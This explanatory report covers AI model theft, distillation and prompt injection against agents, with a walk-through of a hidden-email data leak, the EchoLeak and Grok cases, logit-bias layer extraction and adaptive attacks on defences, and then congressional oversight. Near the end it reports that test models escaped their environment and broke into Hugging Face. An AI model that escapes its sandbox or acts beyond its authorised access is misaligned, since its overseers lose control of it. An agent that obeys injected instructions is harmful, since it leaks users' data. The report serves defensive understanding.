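Two early leaks of whole models began with people who had permission to use them. Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA models in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Neither leak involved a sophisticated break-in, and both suggest that the security of a model's weights depends on everyone who holds a copy.

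The best-known prosecution also concerns an insider. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the US Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The files mainly described Google's chips and data-centre software, so this was a theft of insights, not weights.

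The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that the security company CrowdStrike had linked Chinese hackers to more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies. CrowdStrike said that the hackers were especially looking for AI assets and had kept "persistent access" to some North American technology organisations. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its percentage covers a whole industry and doesn't establish that anyone stole a frontier model. A successful theft might also stay hidden for a long time, because the original file stays in place and the thief has good reason to keep quiet.

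### Working out part of a model from its answers

A customer without access to a model's weights can still learn something about them through the public interface. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of several commercial models by sending ordinary queries and applying algebra to the responses.

Each time a language model chooses a token, it first produces a list of d numbers, called its hidden state, h. The number d is the model's hidden width and is usually a few thousand. The model then multiplies h by a table of weights, W, which has one row for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary and d columns:

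z = Wh

The result, z, contains one score for each token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If V is 100,000, z has 100,000 scores. But they all come from only d numbers, so z can vary in at most d independent ways.

An attacker can use this to find d:

1. Send n different prompts, where n is larger than d, and obtain the full list of scores for each one.
2. Put the lists side by side as the columns of a large table, Z. Since each column is W times some hidden state, Z = WH, where H contains the n hidden states.
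3. Calculate the rank of Z, which is the number of columns that are not combinations of other columns. The rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor, so it is at most d. With enough varied prompts, it equals d.

Real answers contain small rounding errors, which make the columns look slightly more independent than they are. The attacker therefore calculates the singular values of Z, which measure how much of the table lies in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop in their size. If 2,048 values are large and the rest are close to zero, the hidden width is 2,048.

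The same calculation recovers the whole layer, W, with one ambiguity. The attacker can't tell W from WG, where G is any invertible d-by-d table, because the product of WG and G⁻¹H is still WH.

Companies didn't hand out the full list of scores. OpenAI's interface showed log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bonus, B, to the score of any token they chose. A large bonus pushes token i into the visible group. Comparing it with a visible reference token r then cancels the part of the formula that depends on all the other tokens:

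log p(i) − log p(r) = z(i) + B − z(r)

Subtracting B leaves the true difference between the two scores. The attacker can repeat this for every token to build a complete list of differences. Like the original scores, such lists vary in at most d independent ways.

For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that their hidden widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack. The cheap version of the attack needs a single request that both adds a bonus to chosen tokens' scores and returns log-probabilities, so a provider can block it by refusing that combination. Slower versions work without log-probabilities but require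 many more queries.

The last layer is a small part of a large model. With a vocabulary of 200,000 and a hidden width of 16,000, the layer would have 3.2 billion weights, about 0.3% of a trillion-weight model. A competitor could use the width to guess the model's total size, but couldn't run the model with the last layer alone. Distillation is much more useful to someone who wants a working model.

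### How distillation copies abilities

In ordinary distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". For each token, the teacher gives a probability p(x) to every possible next token x, and the student gives its own probability q(x). Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss:

L = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A developer that distils its own model can see all of the teacher's probabilities. An outsider normally sees only the text, so the student learns to give a high probability to the tokens the teacher chose. Each token then carries less information, so the outsider collects more answers to compensate.

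An outsider can also have the teacher grade the student's answers, using the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, or generate thousands of new practice problems. The most valuable material is often the teacher's reasoning, the step-by-step working it writes before its final answer, because the answer alone doesn't include the method used to reach it. Providers therefore usually hide the full reasoning or show only a summary.

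Distillation through an account is cheap compared with training. Collecting 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 32 billion tokens in total, would cost $480,000 at $15 per million tokens, the 2025 list price for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output. The limits on outgoing data that protect weights do not prevent distillation, because the copied material leaves as normal answers to what look like normal customers.

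### What the American developers reported

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, drew wide attention in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model apparently built for very little money. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface as early as 2024.

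In a February 2026 memo to the House select committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and of using new methods to get past OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026). In written testimony to the same committee that April, Mahmood said that Google, Anthropic and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) is the fullest account from a developer. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but it said that three Chinese companies had gained access through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

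| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replacements for politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools |

The roughly 16 million exchanges averaged fewer than 700 per account, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach. The companies bought access from resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The individual questions also looked harmless. Anthropic found the pattern only by comparing accounts, when hundreds of them sent tens of thousands of variations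 on the same request about one narrow skill.

DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Such text may not match what the model actually did, but it is still good material for teaching another model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

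Anthropic said it had identified all three companies "with high confidence" from network addresses, details attached to the requests and signs in the technical infrastructure. Some of the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases other companies in the industry had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attribution on trust. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports limits on exporting advanced chips to China and argued that distillation makes Chinese progress look like evidence that those limits have failed.

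### The White House memo and the September advisory

The US government adopted the developers' accusation on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4 (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). Kratsios wrote that the campaigns relied on "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and on jailbreaks that exposed proprietary information (quoted in ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*). The memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026). Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American developers and help them build defences, according to Axios.

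The memo also predicted that distilled models would prove unreliable as detection improved. Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat closed models on a well-known ranking for web programming. On 22 July, Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced public model at the time. The administration tried to distinguish the alleged conduct from distillation in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quoted Kratsios as saying "legitimate AI distillation" plays a vital role in open innovation.

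On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published the government's most detailed accusation, a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by Chinese developers. The agencies named six companies and said distillation was the "critical core" of how the companies develop models.

| Company | When | American models copied | Purpose, according to the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing and agent functions for R1 and V3 |
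| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Software engineering and mathematics for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Software engineering and customer service for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Coding and agent functions for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT | Step-by-step reasoning |

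The agencies described resellers known as "transfer stations", which offer access to American models at a discount and hide who is using them. Some companies used systems that automatically switched to another route when a provider blocked one. Others bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) observed that the companies ran these operations with the discipline of a production system, even choosing the cheapest route for each request.

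Parts of the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had published the first versions of V3 and R1 by January 2025. It later released updated versions under similar names, which could explain some of the mismatch, but not how it copied models before they were released. The list for Moonshot has 18 models and includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets anyone use them. It also counts one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. These errors don't refute the main charge, which agrees with what Anthropic saw on its own servers, but they make it unwise to rely on the advisory's details about which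 model contributed to which.

The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld pointed out that they presented this as an inference, without direct evidence of state direction. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also distinguished awareness from direction.

### The replies, and how much copying explains

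None of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the advisory a "deliberate attack" on China's progress in AI. Moonshot and the Chinese government had responded at greater length to the earlier accusation about Kimi K3.

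Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, had pointed to the release dates, 1 July for Fable 5 and 15 July for K3, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, because pre-training a model of that size takes much longer than two weeks. It is a weaker argument against the claim that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers, because fine-tuning comes last and can be quick. If MiniMax could redirect its collection to a new model within a day, Moonshot could have gathered useful material in two weeks. The release dates are also irrelevant to whether Moonshot copied older Claude models.

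Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, denied in an interview that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model and said that its gains came mainly from original design (Li, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, divided into 896 groups called experts, and uses 16 of these groups at a time. Moonshot says that this and other changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor. Huang also said that a new training method could get the benefit of 40 trillion tokens from 20 trillion. Li reported that Dean Ball, a strategy executive at OpenAI, attacked K3 on other grounds but accepted that distillation alone could not account for its performance.

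China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the accusations as baseless and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). That may be true, but Chinese developers often publish their weights and invite others to build on them, so distilling their models isn't closely comparable to using false accounts to reach a service that is closed to Chinese customers.

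Several AI researchers quoted by Shen objected to the word "theft", since nobody holds a copyright in a model's output. They have a point about the word, because breaking a company's terms of use is usually a contract matter, even if an American official called it "a heist". Fraudulent accounts and jailbreaks are harder to excuse. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* added that American developers themselves face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who say the companies trained on their work without permission.

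The two sides in the dispute over how much Chinese progress comes from copying may be talking about different stages of training. If Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges with Claude averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to about 7 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the 20 trillion in Huang's example, which is far too little to replace pre-training. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes one of about 800,000 examples, so even the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would be a substantial addition. The true amounts are probably larger, because these figures cover only the campaigns that Anthropic detected on its own service, before Fable 5 existed.

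This makes the more modest version of the accusation easier to believe. Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, as telling reporters that theft by distillation was "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. The agencies went further and called it the core. To settle the matter, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the results, and only the Chinese companies have the data to do that.

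The agencies also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had said in its report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on data. Many journalists and investors ignored that sentence and treated $5.6 million as the price of a frontier model, which was a mistake whether or not DeepSeek copied anything.

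### Stopping distillation without harming customers

The NSA, CISA and FBI made three recommendations to American developers, including better detection, for example by looking for new accounts that immediately use everything their subscription allows. The agencies also wanted model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see, since each sees only part of a campaign that spreads its requests across all of them. SecureWorld noted that the agencies didn't say who would organise this or what legal protection competing companies would have when sharing data.

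The agencies also recommended changing the answers given to suspected distillers. A provider might shorten the reasoning, vary the style or use a different correct method, so that the answers teach a student model less. The provider would not tell the account holder, because a distiller who knew would move to another account. The agencies wanted providers to inform safety researchers and outside testers of such changes. The Next Web objected that every mistake would leave an ordinary customer paying for worse answers with no way of finding out. Such mistakes are a real risk, since a large company testing a model on thousands of similar questions looks a lot like a distiller. Anthropic has said it is developing countermeasures of this kind that would not affect legitimate customers, but it is difficult to see how any provider could guarantee that while it is guessing who the distillers are.

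Stricter identity checks would reduce guesswork about who is using an account. Anthropic tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories that distillers had exploited most often. The checks slow access for honest students and small companies, and they do little to stop a reseller who passes on other people's requests through a genuine business account.

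Hiding the model's reasoning protects the most valuable material, but only if every part of the service keeps it hidden. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 26 October 2026) reported a flaw that the security company Xint had found in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long conversation so that a model can continue working on it. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper. To make long tasks possible, compaction has to carry forward information about earlier reasoning. Other providers that let customers store or resume a model's work will have to protect the same material.

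## Attacks on AI agents in use

An attacker can use prompt injection, which security researchers also call agent hijacking, to take over an AI agent without stealing its weights or altering its training data. Models released in the second half of 2026 resist it much better than earlier ones, but developers have not removed the underlying cause. The more dependable defences limit what a deceived agent can do, which also makes the agent less useful.

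### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

A language model receives instructions and data in one sequence of tokens, so the emails, web pages and search results that an agent fetches appear alongside the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. Markers show where each part begins, but the markers are also tokens, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat the parts differently. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models cannot reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from.

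*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that some text from outside the user's message, such as a tool's documentation, has to influence an agent. A user may also ask an agent to follow the steps in an attached file. Developers therefore can't train a model to ignore every outside instruction. The model has to judge which ones serve the user, and attackers write text to mislead that judgement.

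Suppose Maria has an assistant that can read and search her mailbox, and she asks it to summarise the morning's messages. One is a newsletter from a stranger. Below the visible text is a line in white letters on a white background, which Maria can't see but the assistant reads like any other text. It contains instructions to find out where her sister's surprise party will be and to add a picture to the summary, with the party's location in the picture's web address.

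1. The assistant fetches the new messages, and its software places the newsletter, including the hidden line, in the same sequence as Maria's request.
2. The model treats the hidden line as part of its job and searches the mailbox for the party.
3. The search finds the venue, which the software adds to the sequence.
4. The model writes the summary and includes the picture's address, which now contains the venue.
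5. Maria's mail program tries to load the picture from the stranger's server, and the server records the full address it received.

Maria sees a correct summary, perhaps with a broken image. Each piece of software did something it normally does, and nobody stole her password or installed malware. The stranger could have asked for a contract or a password-reset code instead.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

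Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Maria's assistant has all three, and removing any one would have stopped the leak. If the assistant had been unable to search her older mail, it would not have found the venue. If it had read only messages from people she knows, it would not have seen the hidden line, unless the attacker had taken over a friend's account. If her mail program had refused to load external images and the assistant had no other way to send data, the venue would have appeared only in Maria's summary.

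Blocking the ways an agent can send data out is often the least disruptive of these changes. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how Amazon dealt with a leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. Customers lost some convenience, but the assistant kept its access to their documents. This is harder for an agent that browses the web, because requesting a page sends its address, which can contain private data, to someone else's server. Users can also create the dangerous combination themselves by connecting one company's mailbox tool to another's browsing tool, even if neither would leak anything alone.

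Willison's rule addresses data theft. An agent that cannot send data out can still delete files or change a supplier's bank details if it follows a hidden instruction to do so.

### From EchoLeak to Grok

Early attacks of this kind worked only if the victim took some action. In February 2024, according to *Trust No AI*, a researcher found that a phishing email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents, collect sensitive information from the inbox. Copilot put the information into a link as invisible characters, and when the user clicked the link, the information was sent outside the company. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

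In 2025, the company Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in the same product that let an attacker steal data by sending an email, without the user clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes it as the first zero-click prompt injection exploit in a real product. In the researchers' demonstration, Copilot followed instructions in the email, retrieved other data it had access to and encoded that data in a request the attacker could observe. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known attacks on customers.

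*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the data out from there, so a company that monitored only its own computers and browsers could have missed the leak. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

A flaw in the chatbot Grok was more serious because it was still leaking data when it became public in August 2026, although Grok's developer had known about it since June. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) disclosed that a web page could make Grok give away a user's full chat history. The page contained encrypted instructions, which Grok decrypted. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) explained that safety filters usually scan text without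 decoding it, so they miss the instructions. SC Media also mentioned an attack from the same week that made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password. Adversa sells protection for AI agents, but the weakness it identified is general. A capable model can read disguised text that a simpler filter cannot, so better models may give attackers more ways to get past the filter.

Researchers found all of these flaws. There is little public evidence of victims, but that may be changing. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack agents this way.

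### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker who fails will try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, against attackers who adapted their approach to each one.

The automated attacks worked in a loop. A program wrote some text, tried it on the defended model, scored how close it came to the goal and used the score to write the next version. In one variant, a language model rewrote the most successful texts over many rounds. In another, reinforcement learning also updated the attacking model's weights. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

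Most of the 12 defences had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The results for several prompt injection defences were:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text is trusted | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
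| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate model to flag suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knows the method |

On a fixed list of attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. The filters failed partly because many successful texts presented the harmful step as a routine part of the user's task. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary office mail. On a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers, taken together, succeeded on every test.

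Nasr and colleagues favoured the attackers by setting no tight limit on computing power and letting the search program see how confident a filter was in its decision. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant can't see that confidence level, but can often download the same filter and practise on it. The tests also used different tasks for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. Even so, the results show that a low score against old attacks is weak evidence of security. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell agents and had a commercial interest in finding that the defences worked.

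### Success rates for newer models

Developers report the results of injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Attack success rates fell considerably during 2026, though they depend heavily on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat's report on the February card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. The chance that at least one attack had succeeded by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

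In June, Digital Applied (2026) reported that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Both rates are higher than the 0% for the older Opus 4.6, probably because the test had become harder.

Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reported that its largest gains in agent safety tests were in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and, in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Days earlier, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, had described four research teams breaking AI agents within ten days, including Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. Those attacks came before Opus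 5, so they don't contradict its results.

Resistance to prompt injection continued to improve in two models from September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, described that model as the company's most robust yet on an external prompt injection benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but warned that it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

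TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that in OpenAI's tests, attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked on GPT-5.6. Attacks worked more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, which is where agents encounter hidden instructions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

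Finding no failures in 129 browser scenarios is encouraging, but if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, that result would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. The result also depends on the attacker. In an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. This is a much tougher test than a fixed list of attacks, but people may still find techniques the program doesn't have.

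### How a low rate adds up

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 69 attempts, the chance is about 50%.

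| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a defense cuts an attack's success rate per attempt to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. This helps when each attempt costs money or risks exposure, but it helps less against email, where messages cost almost nothing and a failed attack looks to the recipient like an ordinary newsletter.

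Real attempts are not fully independent. At a success rate of 17.8% per attempt, the formula gives an attacker an 86% chance of breaking Opus 4.6 within ten attempts and makes success almost certain within 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Some scenarios probably broke quickly while others resisted every attempt, so repeated attempts at a difficult target are less likely to succeed than the average rate suggests.

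An attacker with many possible victims doesn't need to keep trying the same one. Someone who sends a single message to 100,000 assistants, each with a 1% chance of following its instructions, can expect about 1,000 successes on average, whether or not the assistants' responses are independent of one another.

Readers of a system card need to check whether an attack success rate is measured per attempt or per scenario. Fable 5's 0.41% rate came from a test with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, it already accounts for repeated attempts and is an excellent result.

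### What each defence costs the user

Training is the least intrusive defence. The developer shows the model many injections and rewards it for continuing with the user's task. The agent keeps all its tools and runs no slower, but the model may become too suspicious and ignore legitimate requests, such as the steps in a file the user asked it to follow. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of MetaSecAlign and similar methods to their reliance on attacks prepared in advance. In image recognition, training worked better when developers generated new attacks against the model throughout training. The falling attack success rates for Claude suggest that developers can do much better than those early methods, but training reduces the probability of failure without eliminating it.

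Design-based defences are built on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey the attacker. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its current task requires. To summarise this morning's messages, Maria's assistant needs to read them, but it doesn't need to search old mail or load pictures. With those limits in place, the attacker would have obtained nothing even if the hidden line had fooled the model completely. However, somebody has to decide in advance what each task needs, and an assistant that keeps stopping to ask for more access loses much of its appeal.

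Such limits are also harder to enforce on some agents than on others. An engineer can easily block a function named "send payment". *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* observes that a web agent works through clicks and keystrokes, and that rules at that level are hard to write and break easily. A click at the same point on the screen may open a menu on one page and confirm a purchase on another.

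A stricter design separates commands from data, much as programmers do for databases. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the data against fixed rules before every action. In Maria's case, the plan would be to fetch the new messages, summarise them and show her the result. The hidden line could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a search of her mailbox because the plan would already be written.

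CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of simulated office tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the protection. That is a modest loss in exchange for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The loss is greater for open-ended work, because an agent can't plan everything in advance when the user says "do whatever Anna's email asks". The guarantee also applies only to what the rules cover, and a false statement in an email can still end up in the agent's summary.

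Asking the user to confirm risky actions keeps the agent flexible, since it can prepare anything and needs approval only to send, pay or delete. But the user has to notice when something is wrong. In the 2024 Copilot attack, the link looked normal because the stolen data in it was invisible, so a user asked to approve that link would have learned very little from the request. People who see dozens of such requests a day also learn to click "yes". Confirmation works best when it is limited to a few actions that are hard to undo, and when ordinary software outside the model's control shows the user exactly what will be sent and to whom.

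Companies can also divide the work between two agents, one that browses the web without private data and one that handles private data without web access. Neither has the full trifecta, but the user has to copy results from one to the other. If the first agent's notes contain a hidden instruction, the user may copy that too, so the second agent still needs strict limits on what it can send out.

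## How Congress investigates and what its powers are

Congress's power to question AI companies, and the agencies that deal with them, comes from its power to make laws, since members need facts to decide whether a law is necessary and whether it works. The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members and their staff, describes informal requests and voluntary answers as the largest and least visible part of this work. If Congress uses subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents, it does so later.

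### What the courts allow

Congress can compel private citizens to give evidence, but only for a valid legislative purpose. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). In 1924 a Senate committee was investigating why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had not prosecuted people involved in Teapot Dome, a scandal over government oil leases. It summoned his brother Mally, an Ohio banker, who refused to appear. A lower court took Mally's side because it thought the Senate was really putting the attorney general on trial. The Supreme Court reversed that decision because Congress could pass laws about the Justice Department, and it presumed that the Senate wanted the information for that reason.

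AI security is clearly a valid subject for a congressional investigation, because Congress could regulate it under its power over interstate commerce. A committee doesn't need a bill in mind to start investigating.

*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limits Congress's power to investigate. John Watkins, a union organiser, told a House committee about his own dealings with Communists but refused to name people who he believed had left the movement. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for contempt because the committee had not made its subject clear enough for him to judge whether the questions were relevant. The Court added that Congress has no general power to expose private affairs and is not "a law enforcement or trial agency".

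A committee can therefore ask an AI company how an intruder reached its servers, in order to decide whether the law should require better security. It can't hold a hearing just to find the company guilty of wrongdoing. In practice this limit is loosely enforced, because courts rarely examine members' motives. When 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI in August 2026, they called for an investigation into the company's "culpability". That alone would be weak ground for a subpoena, but they also called for new federal rules, which would probably be enough.

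*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) concerned House committee subpoenas to President Trump's banks and accounting firm for his personal financial records. The Supreme Court told lower courts to examine such subpoenas more closely, considering whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena was broader than necessary, how strong the evidence of a legislative purpose was, and how much the subpoena would burden the president. The Congressional Research Service reads these tests as specific to presidential papers. An AI company probably couldn't rely on them, though a president might if a committee subpoenaed records of his private dealings with one.

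Companies have other defences, most of them narrow:

- The subject may lie outside the committee's jurisdiction. In 1953 the Supreme Court threw out a conviction because the House had authorised a committee to investigate lobbying, and the witness had sold political books to the public.
- The committee may have broken its own rules. The Court overturned another conviction in 1963 because a committee had not properly considered a witness's request to testify in private.
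- The Fifth Amendment protects people from incriminating themselves, but it doesn't protect companies. An engineer might refuse to answer questions about a breach while the employer still had to produce its records.
- A company can invoke free speech or call a demand unreasonably broad. The Supreme Court has never struck down a congressional subpoena on First Amendment grounds, and in 1960 it upheld a demand for "all records, correspondence, and memoranda" on a subject.

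Attorney-client privilege may matter more than any of these. Companies often have their lawyers commission the investigation of a breach, partly to keep the findings confidential. Committees have long claimed that they can decide whether to honor the privilege, but the Court suggested in *Mazars* that people who receive congressional subpoenas retain it. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold information, because no general rule exempts trade secrets from a congressional subpoena.

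### Letters, briefings and hearings

Any member of Congress can write to a company. A letter takes little effort, and the reply, or the lack of one, becomes public. The Office of Sen. Schatz published a 2024 letter in which senators asked OpenAI how it would stop "malicious actors or foreign adversaries from stealing an AI model", and whether its staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity.

The August 2026 letter was more ambitious, with 23 numbered questions, many in several parts (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The previous month, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Members asked how OpenAI had monitored the models, what safeguards its own rules required, and how often in the past year a model inside the company had exceeded its authorised limits. They also asked OpenAI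 to release the logs.

OpenAI replied a week after the deadline and did not release them. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient" and listed unanswered questions, such as how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission. Anthropic had also replied to a demand for information, and the Office of Rep. Casar said that neither company had been open enough. Neither had broken a law by leaving questions unanswered. Lying to a committee's investigation is a crime that carries up to five years in prison, even when the witness is not under oath. But that law covers inquiries under a committee's authority, so it probably wouldn't apply to answers that members request on their own.

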